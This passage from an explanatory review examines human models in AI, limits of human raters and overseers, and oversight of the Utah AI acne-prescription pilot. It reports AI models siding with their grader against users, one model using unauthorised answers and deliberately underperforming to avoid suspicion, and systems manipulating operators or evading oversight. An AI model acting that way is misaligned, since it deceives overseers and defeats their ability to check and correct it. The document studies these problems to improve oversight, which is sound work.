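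The researchers repeated the test with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law during training. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

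Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training might have changed the models in other ways. The grader was also a program. Still, a model that has learned to predict what its grader will reward could do the same when the grader is a person.

### The transit-design argument

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the field should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work. They distinguished what people want on reflection from how people evaluate results, such as by approving whatever looks good in the time available. They thought human models capture only the evaluations.

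The main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. The developers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from invented cities, then on data from stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The city must then decide whether to build one.

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI system's transport designs more if the system had no model of people. Suppose half of the designs are good and human auditors approve all the good ones. If the system knows only about transport, it can't tailor its bad designs to the auditors, and they might approve 10 percent of them. If it also knows what people find convincing, they might approve 80 percent.

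| System | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models transport only | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 91% |
| Models transport and people | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 56% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an audit is less useful when the system has learned about the auditors. Leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. If auditors reject a design and the developers adjust the system until the auditors accept it, the process still favours designs that fool auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when the developers revise the system, rather than throughout its operation.

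They also argue that human models make programming errors more dangerous. A mistake that reverses a system's objective does less damage if the objective is about puzzles than if it is about human wellbeing. When OpenAI was training GPT-2 on human ratings, a small bug reversed the reward. Raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce little else.

Knowledge of people would also help a faulty system manipulate its operators, hide its activities or find gaps in their oversight. If a system accurately represents and pursues people's values, outsiders could pressure it by threatening what people care about.

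A very detailed simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally, so running or deleting it could be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such mistreatment "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system built to predict people is slightly more likely to develop parts that pursue goals of their own, because people pursue goals.

### Can developers leave people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that these arguments are decisive, and they raise several of the replies themselves. One is that it's hard to say what a system should do without referring to people. In Go, the rules define winning, so this problem doesn't arise. Rodemann and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, played better than the version of AlphaGo that had learned from them. Transport has no rules that define success, so although engineers can measure travel times,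 deciding which district gets a station requires knowing what residents need.

The system also has to predict how many people will take a train at a given fare, so one compromise would be for it to model passengers but not auditors. The separation would be imperfect, since the two groups share many habits of thought, but it would preserve some of the audit's independence.

The risk of manipulation is greater when a system combines predictions about people with general planning and many ways to act. A program that predicts which alerts a radiologist will ignore can't plan a campaign of persuasion, so the claim that a model of people is close to a tool for manipulating them is also too broad.

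The other main reply is that human models arise anyway. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer, and text reveals far more. Learning how people persuade, flatter and take offence helps a model predict the next word of an argument. Before any instruction or preference training, the models that Yang and colleagues tested already chose the user's stated opinion about 72 percent of the time when given two options. They may have been predicting what the person described would say, which itself requires a human model. Earlier evidence on models without this training is mixed, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early finding of flattery did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

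Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop human models than AI trained on human text and video. The leading systems have since learned from human text, so keeping human models out of them is no longer realistic. Leaving out an explicit model of how people change wouldn't help either because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, systems that interact with people will influence them anyway, and developers can't limit an influence they don't model.

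The argument about audits has become stronger, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about models that reason about their auditors in this way. Their advice still applies to checks that don't depend on human impressions. For example, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof will reject an invalid proof, however convincing it looks.

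Nobody has shown that current models contain simulated people with experiences, and the question of their moral status remains open.

### Written principles instead of observed behaviour

Rodemann and colleagues object to one particular use of human data, which is training a system before release to match what people do or prefer. They call this forward empirical alignment, and RLHF is their main example. Their objections come from survey statistics:

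- The raters may differ from the people who will use the system.
- Some people decline to take part or skip sensitive questions, and they may differ from those who answer.
- Raters tend to agree with statements and to favour the first or last option they see.
- The data may omit whatever really explains people's choices.

Training mixes these errors into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. People's choices can also be inconsistent. Most people accept that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C, but in experiments they often break this rule, especially when they have many options. A system that copies their choices will also reproduce this inconsistency.

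One alternative is prescriptive alignment, which starts from principles that people have agreed on and written down. For instance, a system that asks about preferences could apply the consistency rule by recording that someone prefers A to C, without asking, once it learns that they prefer A to B and B to C. This guarantees consistent answers, but if the first answer was a slip, the rule carries the mistake into the inferred preference.

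The other alternative is to correct the system after training, using tools that explain its decisions. People can then see what they are changing, but the explanations must be accurate enough to act on.

To support prescriptive alignment, Rodemann and colleagues compare two ways of choosing words from the same language model, GPT-2 XL. The first scored higher on resemblance to human writing (87 against 83), and the second scored higher on a written standard of coherence and variety (90 against 82). Human judges found the second method's text more coherent in 66 percent of comparisons and more fluent in 59 percent. Resemblance to human text was therefore a poor guide to what readers liked. But the researchers relied on observed human judgements to show this, so the result is stronger evidence for choosing the right human data than for doing without it.

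They also acknowledge a case for RLHF, which has made smaller models perform as well as larger ones on some tasks at lower cost.

Written principles can cause problems even when few people would object to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge that scored its answers against values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values made the model agree inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than suppressing them did. The extra agreement came from how the judge applied the values. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

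## Specifying and deploying systems that people must oversee

People often make a risky system acceptable by adding someone who can stop it. For example, the specification, the document that sets out what a system must do and under what conditions, might require a doctor to approve every output. If it doesn't also state how many outputs a doctor can check properly in an hour, it doesn't account for the errors an overloaded doctor could miss.

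### Five limits of human judgement

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI developers depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to supervising finished systems. They name five bottlenecks in this judgement. The examples here come from training and deployment.

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased, context-sensitive judgement | A rater's preference between two answers changes when a third, irrelevant answer appears beside them |
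| Plural and contested values | Raters disagree about how blunt medical advice should be, and the reward model learns an average |
| Limited attention and throughput | An auditor has to spot rare failures in a stream of agent actions that are nearly all fine |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A reviewer sees that a patient's skin improved with a cream, but not whether it would have improved anyway |
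| Limited expertise | A rater has to choose between two programs without being able to tell whether either will run |

The auditor and the programs come from *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work. The effect of irrelevant options comes from a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, an overlapping group, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*.

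Hiring more raters increases throughput, but it does little about a bias they all share and can't supply missing expertise. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), raters often agree too little about complex reasoning and code, which limits what a reward model can learn from their ratings. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback as a channel with a fixed capacity. Once a model has learned all the channel can carry about people's values, further training fits the raters' quirks instead.

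More raters won't settle a disagreement about values either, but a specification can at least state whose judgement counts.

AISI's agenda lists possible remedies, such as giving more weight to confident raters, pooling their answers or letting them discuss a case first. Extra time, a less obvious remedy, is best used on cases of medium difficulty, because easy cases need little of it and raters may make no progress on the hardest ones however long they look.

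### Do people add anything to an AI judge?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on the kind of judgement that oversight requires, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive, and others tested facts or reasoning. The 416 raters came from an online recruitment site, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer.

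| | Claude Sonnet right | Claude Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right 62.5 percent of the time and Sonnet 65.3 percent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time. People added more than a second AI model did. On the test questions, the same perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini would have been right 74.9 percent of the time, compared with 78 to 79 percent for either model paired with people.

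These figures describe tasks that are still hard for models. The researchers kept only datasets where a screening model scored below 70 percent. They rejected some where it scored about 96 percent, which would have left people few errors to correct.

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

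| | Alone | With Sonnet's options | Alone | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people answered more questions correctly when the model was already right, but far fewer when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so it didn't reflect the fact that they were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes, which was what made them useful. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's options and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's subtasks.

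Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. In the deception dataset Liars' Bench, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed option was right, only 11 percent of the raters who picked a listed option chose the right one. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, which left little for people to do.

The researchers also tried combining the answers afterwards, for instance by taking the more confident one. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each, chosen in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources, because confidence was too weak a guide to which answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence would favour the right one about 73 percent of the time, and agreement among the raters would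 do so only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These results are discouraging for plans to improve oversight by pooling raters.

The comparison has weaknesses. Different people took part in each condition, and the records don't show whether the researchers assigned them at random. The assistants also had no web search, even on two factual datasets where the models could search when answering alone. That may partly explain why accuracy on one of these datasets fell by 26 points with Sonnet's options.

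Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice, or showing them evidence without the model's verdict. In an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, search results without a verdict led to more appropriate reliance.

### Whether agents wear out their overseers

The raters in that study worked in short sessions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss what happens to people who oversee agents for months. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators with less practice and less awareness of the situation, and so least prepared for the moments when they have to step in.

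Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them.
2. It asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.
3. People who no longer do the task themselves lose the skill they need to judge it.
4. Developers may treat the approvals as evidence of success and train the next version on them. That version then learns to produce work that a tired person will approve.

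Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs can partly solve this problem, but point out that reading an explanation takes attention, which overseers are already running out of. Better interfaces also cannot fix shifts that are too long or targets that reward speed.

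The most ambitious objection is that better-aligned systems won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such systems depend on advances nobody has demonstrated. If developers plan to build them by training on people's preferences, they need raters whose judgement is still good.

The reply about alignment is the strongest, because it holds even if systems improve quickly. The claim about lasting damage to skills is less well supported. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from writing tasks, older kinds of automation and developers' accounts of their own work. It doesn't estimate how fast a person overseeing an agent declines or how much a break helps them recover.

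The proposed remedies are still easy enough to try. Employers can rotate staff, have them do some work without AI, and make sure that the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from approving it. Developers can group related actions into one review and have software check whatever doesn't require human judgement. Users may dislike some of these changes, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that let them rely on them too much.

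### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or reverse them. They must also stay alert to automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

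Article 14 is unusual in naming a human weakness, automation bias, that designers have to allow for. But a warning in the manual can make people aware of this bias without changing how many errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that such frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors asks medical-device manufacturers to test the final design with people who represent its intended users. In realistic conditions, these people carry out the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If a problem affects one user in ten, a test with 15 people has a 79 percent chance of revealing it. But a single session can't show whether the same people will still be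 checking carefully after six months.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults with mild to moderate acne scan their face with an app and answer medical questions. The system then picks one of eight creams and gels, or refers the patient to a doctor. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of oversight:

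1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

Accounts of the review schedule differ. HealthDay reports weekly reviews in the middle stage, followed by monthly checks of at least 10 percent of prescriptions. *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from the local radio station KDXU, reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. The interval matters because a review after the fact can only shorten the time a patient uses the wrong cream.

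The plan assumes that physicians notice errors. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in over 96 percent of the company's internal tests. A physician would therefore approve about 24 prescriptions for each one they might question. The table gives the highest true error rate at which physicians would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding no serious errors.

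| Prescriptions reviewed | Physicians catch every error | Physicians catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

After 100 clean reviews, the rate of serious errors could still be several percent. Later sampling reveals even less. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are seriously wrong, a physician who checks a tenth of the prescriptions and catches half of the errors in those has only a 40 percent chance of finding any.

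Nolla has to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and it also has to report how often its system agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. As with the blood-clot tool, a high agreement rate doesn't show that anyone is checking carefully. Here, the rate could even rise as the physicians pay less attention.

Results from an earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, show how much an agreement rate depends on the definition of agreement. According to a secondhand report on Human Progress, a website that collects good news, at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent of the renewals the system recommended. If the two physicians judged independently, each could have agreed with only 83 percent, because 1 − 0.17² is about 0.97. Physicians probably agree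 with each other more often than independent judgment would predict, which would put the individual figure higher.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to staged designs in general. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But under continuous review, a physician who approves thousands of harmless creams may stop paying attention. Nolla's chief executive argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For treatments like these, it could be better to check fewer prescriptions and do it properly.

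The rule for moving between stages is the weaker part of the plan. In the published accounts, oversight loosens after a set number of patients, regardless of what the reviews found. HealthDay reports that two other Utah pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

To justify each step, Nolla and the state would need four measurements:

- **Independent choices.** For some patients, a physician picks a treatment from the photographs and medical history before seeing the system's choice.
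- **Errors caught.** The company adds fictional patients with wrong prescriptions to the review queue and counts how many the physicians reject. Cybernews reports that two physicians review the first stage, so the company would have to spread these cases out to keep errors from seeming common.
- **Time per review.** If physicians take less time and approve just as much, or spend no longer on difficult cases, they may have stopped checking.
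- **Results for patients.** The app already asks patients about their progress every week, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes. These answers don't depend on the reviewers' attention, but the company would also have to follow up patients who stop replying.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors and timing too, but warn that both are forms of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the data to rank staff, and staff who know the measure may learn to score well on it without checking more carefully.

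### What a specification should contain

A specification for the X-ray system or a coding agent would have the same gaps. Five items would cover most of them. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example for the acne system |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Who uses and who oversees the system, with what training and workload | Adults with mild to moderate acne; physicians who review at most 60 cases a day |
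| Assumed reliance | How many errors overseers catch and how much good work they reject | 80% of wrong prescriptions caught, 2% of right ones rejected |
| Override rates | The expected range, and how to tell why it changed | 4 to 6% of prescriptions |
| Drift | Which changes to track in the cases, the system and the people | Skin types, software versions, errors caught each month |
| Triggers for review | What result leads to what action, and who decides | Fewer than 70% of planted errors caught: approve every prescription in advance again |

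The assumed reliance should come from a test with the intended users. Once developers have it, they can work out the override rate to expect. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of errors that overseers catch and f the share of good outputs that they reject, then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

A fall in this rate can be good or bad news:

| | Wrong outputs (e) | Errors caught (d) | Good outputs rejected (f) | Override rate | Errors that get through |
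|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4% | 80% | 2% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Better system | 1% | 80% | 2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Tired overseers | 4% | 40% | 1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The override rate roughly halves in both later cases, but when the overseers are tired, three times as many errors get through as at launch. Either case could explain why the radiologists came to reject fewer of the flagged clots. Planting errors can distinguish the two cases because it measures d directly.

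Drift also includes deliberate changes. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the service might one day accept patients from the age of 13. Teenagers would be a new group of users, as would patients with conditions that none of the first 500 had. A new version of the model would also make the earlier reviews out of date, even if its average accuracy rose.

A trigger has little effect unless somebody has the authority to act on it. The specification should name that person, and their pay shouldn't depend on keeping the system running. In Utah, it could be the physician the medical licensing board chose to oversee the reviews.
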